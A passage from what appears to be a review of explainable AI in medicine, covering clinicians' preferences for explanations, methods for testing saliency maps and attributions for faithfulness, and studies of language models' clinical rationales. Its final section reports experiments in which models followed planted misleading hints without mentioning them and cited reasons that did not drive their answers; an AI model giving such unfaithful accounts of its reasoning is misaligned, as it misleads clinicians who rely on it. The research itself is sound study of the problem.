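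Clinicians also want an explanation to help them decide what to do. Ten of the 14 Australians wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. They had less use for factors like length of stay, since they already knew that patients who stay longer are at greater risk. In Singapore, the tool had no clear instructions on how to respond to a high score, and staff came to see using it as a matter of procedure rather than care.

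The clinicians wanted a recommendation, which existing explanation methods are poorly suited to give. Six of the German participants thought counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment, because the table showed which changes would lower the predicted risk. But a counterfactual can easily be mistaken for a recommendation. One of the changes was a higher haemoglobin level, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong step.

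### Brevity and communication

Clinicians consistently ask for less detail on the first screen. In Brown and colleagues' survey of 39 American nurses and physicians, 30 preferred to see only the few most important factors, and 32 of the 38 who answered a similar question about rules preferred a short list of conditions. Physicians in Montreal liked a heat map that Shulha had reduced to the patches accounting for 90% of the risk score, and they liked being able to switch it off.

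The Dutch participants wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail available on request. Mingels and colleagues showed them three ways of documenting a model. Participants liked the model card least, which states a model's purpose, training data, validation, performance and limits. The version they saw was meant mainly for developers. They preferred the first page of Model Facts, a format designed for clinicians, but noted that it left out the size of the training data.

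Short explanations can still confuse people. Haas and colleagues briefly introduced each explanation before asking about it, but six of the 15 participants at first mistook three separate counterfactuals for one patient's results over time. Another participant did not know what a SHAP value was.

There is much less evidence on whether clinicians can use explanations when talking to other people. Four of the German participants thought the SHAP chart would help them talk to patients, and two disagreed. One cardiologist said patients do not need the numbers and want to know whether they will get better, get worse or stay the same. Another thought a short rule would work well in a discharge letter to a general practitioner. Haas and colleagues asked participants to imagine these conversations but did not observe any.

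A junior doctor in Australia saw a risk in explanations that are easy to repeat. The doctor expected clinical teams to use such tools as "bargaining chips" with each other, because people trust figures on a screen more than a colleague's intuition. People at a review meeting about the sepsis case could likewise give a neat chart too much weight.

### Experience, role and stakes

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help to establish trust at first and matter less as users gain experience. The idea is reasonable, but the support for it is thin. Of the 14 participants, only two said that the need for explanations depends on experience, and only three had worked for less than ten years.

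Experience may not protect clinicians from bad advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian specialists to assess a model's predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The more experienced specialists tended to agree with the model more often, although half of its predictions were wrong. The sample is too small for this to be more than weak evidence.

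Doctors and nurses may also want different things. In Brown and colleagues' survey, physicians rated explanations as more important after working through five cases, but nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because physicians make more diagnoses and treatment plans, while nurses more often follow set protocols. In Singapore, unclear roles and professional hierarchy left staff with little sense that acting on the tool was their job. A better explanation would not fix that, because the hospital has to decide who must respond to a score.

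What clinicians want from an explanation also depends on the stakes. An Australian nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software allocates a bed than when it helps tell pneumonia from a chronic lung disease. A doctor in the same study would trust a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. In *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles*, staff feared that a high predicted risk of lasting pain could lead to a patient being refused surgery.

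The doctor with the sepsis alert has reason to want a detailed explanation because the stakes are high, but she also needs one she can read quickly. Eight of the German participants favoured combining explanations, and one proposed showing the SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals available on a click. This design would suit the doctor if she had time to open the counterfactuals.

### Clinicians and developers

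The AI experts in the Dutch study paid most attention to technical characteristics and performance scores. The clinicians wanted to know how to interpret an output and how much weight to give it relative to their own judgement.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be a bad choice if it struck the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. An expert suspected that most doctors assume the AUC applies equally to every group of patients, which it may not.

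Clinicians found it easier to think in terms of false positives and false negatives. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis, and that at the hospital's chosen threshold the alert system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would then produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and miss four patients. A doctor can use these figures to work out that about one alert in seven is correct, which she can't do from the AUC.

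The two groups also differed over who should decide whether a model is suitable for a patient. AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves, and one argued that a person in their sixties may function like someone over 70. The experts said they needed clinicians' help to identify a model's limitations and likely misuses.

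Mingels and colleagues first concluded that better information would probably help clinicians to assess these systems. In a reanalysis, they questioned the assumption that trust depends mainly on filling gaps in knowledge. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a model independently and relied on its developers, expert review boards or regulators to do so. One wanted AI tools to go through phased trials like those for new medicines. If these views are typical, many clinicians want someone competent to vouch for the tool, and whoever does so should be accountable for the assessment. However, both papers draw on the same 16 interviews, and only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in AI.

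### Which explanations do clinicians prefer?

For predictions from patient records, clinicians usually rate feature attribution highest. For medical images, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 33 physicians favoured a written report together with a box drawn around part of the image. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that early-career clinicians in Bangladesh preferred a hybrid explanation of risks in pregnancy.

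| Study | Participants | What they compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 39 US nurses and physicians | Attribution, counterfactuals, rules | Attribution |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 German cardiovascular staff | SHAP, counterfactuals, rules | SHAP, ranked first by 12 |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 Italian specialists | SHAP, a decision tree, a Bayesian network | SHAP overall |
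| Wagner and Schlippe | 33 physicians | Text, visual and combined explanations of images | Box plus report |
| *Bridging the Trust Gap* | 14 clinicians in Bangladesh | Several formats, over three cases | Hybrid, in 30 of 42 responses |

The preference for attribution is sometimes small. Brown and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Attribution averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30, all between neutral and mild agreement. When participants rated the three types again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see more than one type.

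Preferences also varied by specialty. In the Italian study, infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency specialists chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36% of the time. One emergency specialist liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Even two specialists who rated explanations of the same cases did not reach moderate agreement.

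Some of the preference for SHAP may be due to how it was presented. Haas and colleagues showed SHAP as a coloured bar chart, counterfactuals as a table of numbers and rules as text. Participants praised the chart for being quick to read, and counterfactuals might have done better in a well-drawn chart.

The Italian specialists gave their lowest ratings to the Bayesian network, a model that represents how its variables depend on one another. It was the only interpretable model in the comparison, and the other two explanations were post hoc accounts of a separate, opaque model. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that participants may have had too little training to read the network. Whatever the reason, doctors will not necessarily find an interpretable model clear.

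### Preferences and performance

These studies record what clinicians like and what they believe they understand, which don't reliably show how well they use the advice. Bergomi and colleagues told the specialists in their study that some predictions were wrong, but the specialists still agreed with 86% of all predictions on average. Half of the 100 responses concerned wrong predictions, so the specialists must have accepted the wrong prediction in at least 36 of those 50 responses, even if they accepted every correct one. The two participants who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time.

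There are reasons to be cautious about that result. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The cases with wrong predictions also seemed harder and always came after those with correct ones. Nobody assessed the cases without explanations, so the study cannot show that explanations caused the high agreement. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of the physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and half of the participants trusted false ones.

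Clinicians can also misread an explanation. Nine of the 15 German participants thought the SHAP chart, the one they liked best, gave them useful information about the accuracy of the prediction, but attributions contain no such information.

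## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness?

The clinicians who praised SHAP charts were judging whether the charts made sense to them. They could not judge whether the charts were faithful, because nobody can directly observe the reasons for a model's output. An engineer can print every number that a neural network computes to produce a risk of 0.60, but those millions of multiplications don't include a statement of how lactate affected the result. The explanation method derives that statement from the numbers, so the engineer can't check it by looking it up in the printout.

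Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by working out what else should be true if an explanation is faithful and checking whether it is. For example, if lactate drove the score, changing the lactate value should change the score. Each test checks one such consequence and can give the wrong answer. The rationales that language models write need separate tests.

### Localisation measures plausibility

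Many studies of saliency maps measure localisation, which is how well a map matches a radiologist's outline of the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a second group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to set a human standard. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its brightest pixel fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the second group, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. On the stricter measure of overlap between the map and the outline, Grad-CAM was about a quarter worse than the second group.

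These figures measure plausibility. The network recognised medical devices such as tubes, one of the ten findings, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have pointed to the wrong place, or it may have correctly shown that the network had learned to use other visible differences in patients with devices. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the network or the explanation method is to blame.

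*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* describes a similar check as a test of explainability. A radiologist rated 150 saliency maps from a network that analyzes three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. Such maps don't help a radiologist find the lesion, but the ratings don't show whether the network relied on it.

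### Replacing or deleting inputs

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change an input and run the model again. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.60 for our patient and the explanation lists lactate first. An engineer replaces only his lactate with a typical value, and the risk falls to 0.58. The engineer then restores the lactate and substitutes a typical value for an input that is not on the list, the hour at which someone ordered the blood test. The risk falls to 0.25.

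The hour of the blood test, which the explanation did not list, changed the score by 0.35, while the lactate result, which it did list, changed the score by 0.02. If the hospital's threshold is 0.40, the hour determined whether the doctor received an alert. The hour may matter because staff order blood tests in the middle of the night mainly for patients who worry them, in which case the score partly reflects their suspicions. A doctor who repeated the lactate test to check the alert would be checking an input that had hardly affected it.

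The result for the hour is stronger evidence than the result for lactate. A patient can have a blood test at any hour, so changing the hour still gives a realistic patient. But bicarbonate in the blood usually falls when lactate builds up, and by replacing only the lactate value, the engineer has created a patient with low bicarbonate and normal lactate. If the training data contained few such patients, the model's output for this one may be close to arbitrary. The model may also get the same information from bicarbonate. In that case, replacing both values might lower the predicted risk a lot, and lactate mattered more than the 0.02 suggests.

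For images, researchers usually delete patches one at a time, starting with the most important on the map, and record the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. They may also run the test in reverse, starting from an empty image and restoring the most important patches first. They have to decide what to put in place of each deleted patch.

This decision can change the result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied seven saliency methods to a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. The table gives the area under the confidence curve (roughly the average confidence during deletion) for three of the methods and for random deletion. Lower values are better.

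| Order of deletion | Black patches | White patches | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods look about as bad as random deletion. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because the patches make the scan so unlike the training data that the model's confidence collapses wherever they are placed. Attention masking leaves part of the scan out of the network's calculation instead of painting over it. It shows clear differences between the methods, but it only works for transformers, one type of neural network. A vendor who reported a single column could make the same explanation look useless or good, depending on the column.

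The network in this study classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The faithfulness test is still valid, since a map can be faithful to an inaccurate model, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

Another option is to retrain the model on data with the important inputs removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues did this and found that several explanation methods performed close to random. But retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different inputs from the one the hospital uses.

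Researchers also disagree about what counts as passing a test. Lago and colleagues masked the brightest region of a map and ran the network again. In one example the prediction stayed the same but the map changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher faithfulness. This is hard to accept, because if the network gives the same answer without the region, it probably didn't need it.

#### Faithful maps that miss the cancer

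Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, measured localisation and faithfulness separately on 1,345 mammogram views that showed cancer. The maps explained three types of network trained to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. For each map, Jaheen replaced up to 20% of the breast pixels with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, once starting with the pixels the map ranked most important and once with those it ranked least important. A map passed if the cancer score fell further when the most important pixels were replaced first. Maps passed in 94% to 99% of views.

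Many maps still missed the cancer. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Part of this gap arose because dense breasts more often had calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which the maps located less well than solid lumps.

The networks also seem to be partly responsible. Jaheen filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and found that the scores depended less on the lesion in dense breasts than in others. So a map that highlights an area other than the cancer may correctly show that the network relied on something else.

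However, a map passes as long as its top-ranked pixels matter more than its bottom-ranked ones, so a passing map can still leave out much of what the network used.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so a faithful map of the same image should look very different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

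Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image, produces strikingly similar pictures without using a network. A crisp outline of a tumour might therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network had found the tumour, although it shows only that the tumour has edges.

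Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and someone judging by eye could have missed this change.

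Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If an explanation method produces much the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't show how images relate to their labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits for a network trained on shuffled labels.

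#### The same test on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and one for pneumonia. They measured localisation as well as faithfulness. Five methods failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images.

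XRAI, which marks whole regions instead of single pixels, had the best localisation in both collections but failed the randomisation test in both. By these measures, it was the most plausible of the eight methods but not faithful.

Even XRAI was not very good at localisation. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. Arun and colleagues also tested an average of all the radiologists' outlines, which shows where a pneumothorax usually appears and is the same for every patient. This average scored 0.142, and none of the other seven methods did significantly better.

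A weakness of the randomisation test is that its results depend on how researchers run it. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed in the 2018 study but passed on both sets of X-rays. Plain gradients passed on the pneumonia images but failed on the pneumothorax images. Researchers have to decide how much a map must change to pass. Arun and colleagues required the new map to resemble the original less than two different patients' maps typically resemble each other. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

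Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights in some way, so the map could still highlight the wrong region.

### Planting a known cue

Researchers can make up for the lack of a known right answer by designing training data in which a chosen cue determines the label. They then train a model on the data and check whether the explanation picks out the cue. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used a similar test on images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The saliency maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

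A hospital's engineers could do the same with the scanner label from the tumour example by adding it to every scan with a tumour and to no others, training a classifier, and checking whether the map highlights the corner. They would also need to cover the label and confirm that the output changes, because the classifier might have learned to recognise tumours anyway. Lago and colleagues describe a related check for other kinds of data, in which testers explain a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree's rules.

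A planted cue is usually much simpler than what a clinical model learns, so a method that finds a label in the corner of an image could still miss a classifier's reliance on the image's overall contrast. The test also uses a specially trained model, and the method may do worse on the one used on the ward.

### Repeating the explanation after small changes

If a slight change to the input doesn't change the prediction, one would expect the explanation to stay much the same. Lago and colleagues tested this on 150 synthetic mammograms with two methods related to Grad-CAM. They lowered the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but the explanation maps changed noticeably. Two scans of the same patient on different machines could therefore produce different explanations of the same result.

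However, a stable explanation need not be faithful. A list that put lactate first for every patient would be stable even if the model did not rely on lactate. An unstable explanation can also be faithful, if the model's output changes erratically when its inputs change slightly.

In a harder version of this test, Arun and colleagues separately trained two networks of the same design and compared their maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for pneumothorax ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method. These scores don't clearly count against the methods, because two networks can be almost equally accurate and still rely on different inputs, as McDermid and colleagues' ventilator networks seemed to. Faithful explanations of two such networks should differ.

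### Agreement between methods

A hospital could also run several explanation methods on one prediction and see whether they agree, though often they don't. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in six ways. The simplest is the share of top factors that two lists have in common:

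$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

Here *A_k* and *B_k* are the top *k* factors from the two methods. Suppose one method lists lactate, blood pressure and heart rate for our patient, and another lists lactate, heart rate and age. They share two of three factors, so feature agreement is 0.67. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only factors in the same position in both lists. Only lactate is, so rank agreement is 0.33.

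They compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs, none of it medical. For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The lists for defendants overlapped more, but some overlap was guaranteed because that dataset has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

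How closely two explanation methods agreed on photographs depended on the methods and on the size of the image parts they scored. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, both scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

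Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A hospital that received two conflicting lists for the same alert would probably have no better way to choose between them.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, like SHAP's two lists for our patient, which used different comparison groups. Methods that fill gaps with similarly unrealistic values can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A developer can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

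### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the doctor's question. Replacing the hour of the blood test while keeping all the other inputs in place lowered the predicted risk by 0.35. In a model with 55 inputs, the Shapley formula gives that comparison a weight of 1/55. If adding the hour made no difference whenever one or more of the other inputs was missing, its Shapley value would be about 0.006, and SHAP would leave it off a short list of the most important inputs.

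*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this problem that covers any method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison group. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

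The theorem is about using an attribution to infer how the model would respond if an input changed. A doctor might want to know whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower the predicted risk. In the simplest case, lactate is the model's only input, so the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction. The table shows two such models for a patient with a lactate of 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
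|---|---|---|
| Risk if lactate were 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Risk at the actual lactate of 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risk if lactate were 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average risk in the comparison group | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attribution for lactate | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A slightly higher lactate raises the predicted risk in model A and lowers it in model B. The attribution is 0.30 in both, so the doctor can't tell from it which model she has.

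Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. Choose any behaviour near the patient and any attribution. A sufficiently flexible model can have both, because its predictions for very different patients can shift the average until the attribution comes out as chosen. It follows that, for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours,

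$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models in which risk rises with lactate. Its sensitivity is then how often it is guaranteed to be right about those models, and its specificity is how often it is guaranteed to be right about models in which risk falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already adds up to 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the comparison group includes patients unlike this one, and that the model can combine straight-line pieces freely, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Under these conditions, every way of reading attributions fails for some models, but the model a hospital has bought may not be one of them. The theorem does not show that SHAP divides up a prediction incorrectly.

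To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, on subjects such as wine, credit and handwritten digits. None of the datasets was clinical. They varied one input at a time to see how the output changed, then checked whether the attributions had predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

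Standard attributions can also fail when inputs are correlated, which is common in medical records. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can happen even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups of inputs, such as a single score for lactate and bicarbonate in our example. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups, so grouping does not solve every problem.

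Several methods still work despite the theorem. If the model is a plain weighted sum, the common attribution methods describe it correctly. For a very small change in the input, the gradient shows how the output would change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and check the output, as the engineer did with the hour of the blood test.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running a model repeatedly can answer such questions reliably if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. In one example, about 20,000 runs would detect a ten-pixel watermark's effect on the output more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching generally for shortcuts.

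## Do language models give the real reasons for their clinical advice?

SHAP and Grad-CAM calculate an explanation from a model by a fixed procedure, whereas a language-model assistant writes its own. If the doctor with the sepsis alert types her patient's details into such an assistant, it might reply that early sepsis is likely because his lactate is high and his heart rate is rising. The reasons a language model writes to support its answer, like these two, are called a rationale.

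A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and it produces its rationale the same way as its answer. No step in this process checks what led to the answer. Medical writing often links sepsis to a high lactate, so the model could cite a high lactate in its rationale even if lactate had no effect on its answer.

A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so these steps can affect the answer, but they don't always. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made a mistake in their written steps on a maths problem and still gave the right answer, so something other than those steps must have produced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing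 that the steps tend to reflect how the model reached its answer when it needs them to solve the problem, but that models often keep writing long after the answer is fixed. A doctor can't tell from reading the steps whether they helped produce the answer or were written after it was fixed.

### What clinicians see

OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature, had 703,265 monthly users in the United States in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. About half of their questions concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. A French-language article on the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Clinicians are presumably less able to spot a bad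 reason for advice outside their field.

Besides text, OpenEvidence's assistant can now display survival curves from the original trials and cancer guidelines as interactive flowcharts, next to details from the patient's record such as several years of blood pressure readings (Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). In July 2026, the company added a grade for the quality of the cited literature (Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*).

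Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that an OpenEvidence model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give a complete and correct answer even though its stated reasoning did not cause that answer. The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning therefore needs to be tested separately from the accuracy of its answers.

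### Deleting a cited reason

Researchers usually test a rationale by deleting or changing a finding it cites and asking the model again, much like the engineer's test of the lactate value. A case described in prose has no fixed list of inputs, so they first have to decide what counts as a finding and how to remove it.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran this test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. The models gave an answer, their reasoning and a short list of the clinical concepts behind it. Bolla and colleagues then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The score for a question is

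$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The causal faithfulness score (CFS) averaged 23.3%, meaning that fewer than one in four cited concepts made a difference on its own. The share was 19.2% for symptoms (156 concepts) and 31.8% for anatomy (170 concepts), the highest category. Some concepts may be in the wrong category because they were sorted by simple rules.

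One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel at the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone, and cited five concepts. Removing the jaw and palate findings or the mother's substance use from the question didn't change the answer, but removing the malformed vessel did. The other two concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, also counted as causal. However, these are conclusions drawn from the case rather than findings in it, so it isn't clear what Bolla and colleagues removed from the question.

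They also asked each question ten times and had GPT-4o-mini reword it in three ways without changing the clinical facts. The table compares how often the answer changed.

| Model | Correct answers | Changed after deleting a cited concept | Changed after rewording | Repeat runs that gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
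| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer more often than deleting a supposed reason did. OpenBioLLM gave a different answer in 27% of repeat runs of an identical question, about as often as it did after a deletion. Bolla and colleagues describe no correction for this, so they may have counted some concepts as causal because of random changes in the answers.

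Bolla and colleagues' most surprising result was that deletions changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Chance may also help to explain the difference, because a model is more likely to be wrong on questions where its answer varies even when nothing is deleted, and such an answer can change no matter what the researchers delete.

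Different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. A hospital might therefore treat two matching diagnoses as stronger confirmation than they are. But the concepts a single model cited also overlapped by only 3% to 13% between repeat runs. The models may often have described the same finding in different words.

### When several findings each suffice

As with lactate and bicarbonate, the answer can stay the same even if the assistant used the reason being tested. Suppose the assistant answers "sepsis" whenever a patient has either a high lactate or low blood pressure, and this patient has both. A rationale that cites both is accurate, but it scores zero because either finding alone is enough to produce the answer.

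Deleting both findings at once distinguishes this assistant from one that ignores them and relies on something else, such as the time of the blood test.

| Deleted from the case | Assistant that uses either finding | Assistant that uses neither |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| Blood pressure | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| Both | No sepsis | Sepsis |

Five cited concepts have 31 possible combinations, so a full test takes much longer than deleting them one at a time.

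This kind of redundancy seems likely in Bolla and colleagues' data. On easy questions, only 3.5% of deletions changed MiniMax-M2.5's answer, compared with 38.2% on hard ones. An easy exam question often has several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them would produce this pattern. Bolla and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of shortcuts on the easy questions, though they acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their score.

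In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower share with ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 100 MedQA questions, blanking out the text behind a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. They call this a lower bound on the steps' influence, because testing steps one at a time misses the combined influence of steps that work together.

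### Reasons the rationale leaves out

When a model has redundant reasons for an answer, removing one of them may not change the answer, even if the model relied on it. Redundancy can't explain why an answer changes when researchers alter something the rationale never mentioned, so omissions are better evidence that a rationale is unfaithful.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for both problems in 30 MedQA questions about patients. A second language model rewrote each question without one finding at a time. They collected 50 answers to every version, which lets them separate a real shift from chance better than a single repeat can. For each finding, they estimated how much its removal shifted the spread of answers and how often the explanations cited it as an influence. Their score is the correlation between the two:

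$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(\text{effect on the answers},\ \text{rate of citation})$$

A score of 1 means the explanations cite findings in proportion to their effect, and 0 means the two are unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were few questions, and Claude's plausible range ran from 0.01 to 0.59.

In one question, a 19-year-old woman with an apparent eating disorder collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of long-term treatment more than any other finding (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07). Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when findings are correlated.

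#### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also test for omissions by adding a misleading hint and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in about half of the cases. Always putting the correct answer second in the example questions had misled older models, but it had almost no effect on these three.

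In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They planted six kinds of hint in general-knowledge and science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public and found much higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time. Young used more explicit hints and a looser rule for what counted as a mention, so the rates depend on the test as well as the model. Reasoning models seem to be better than earlier ones at disclosing a hint's influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time,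 compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

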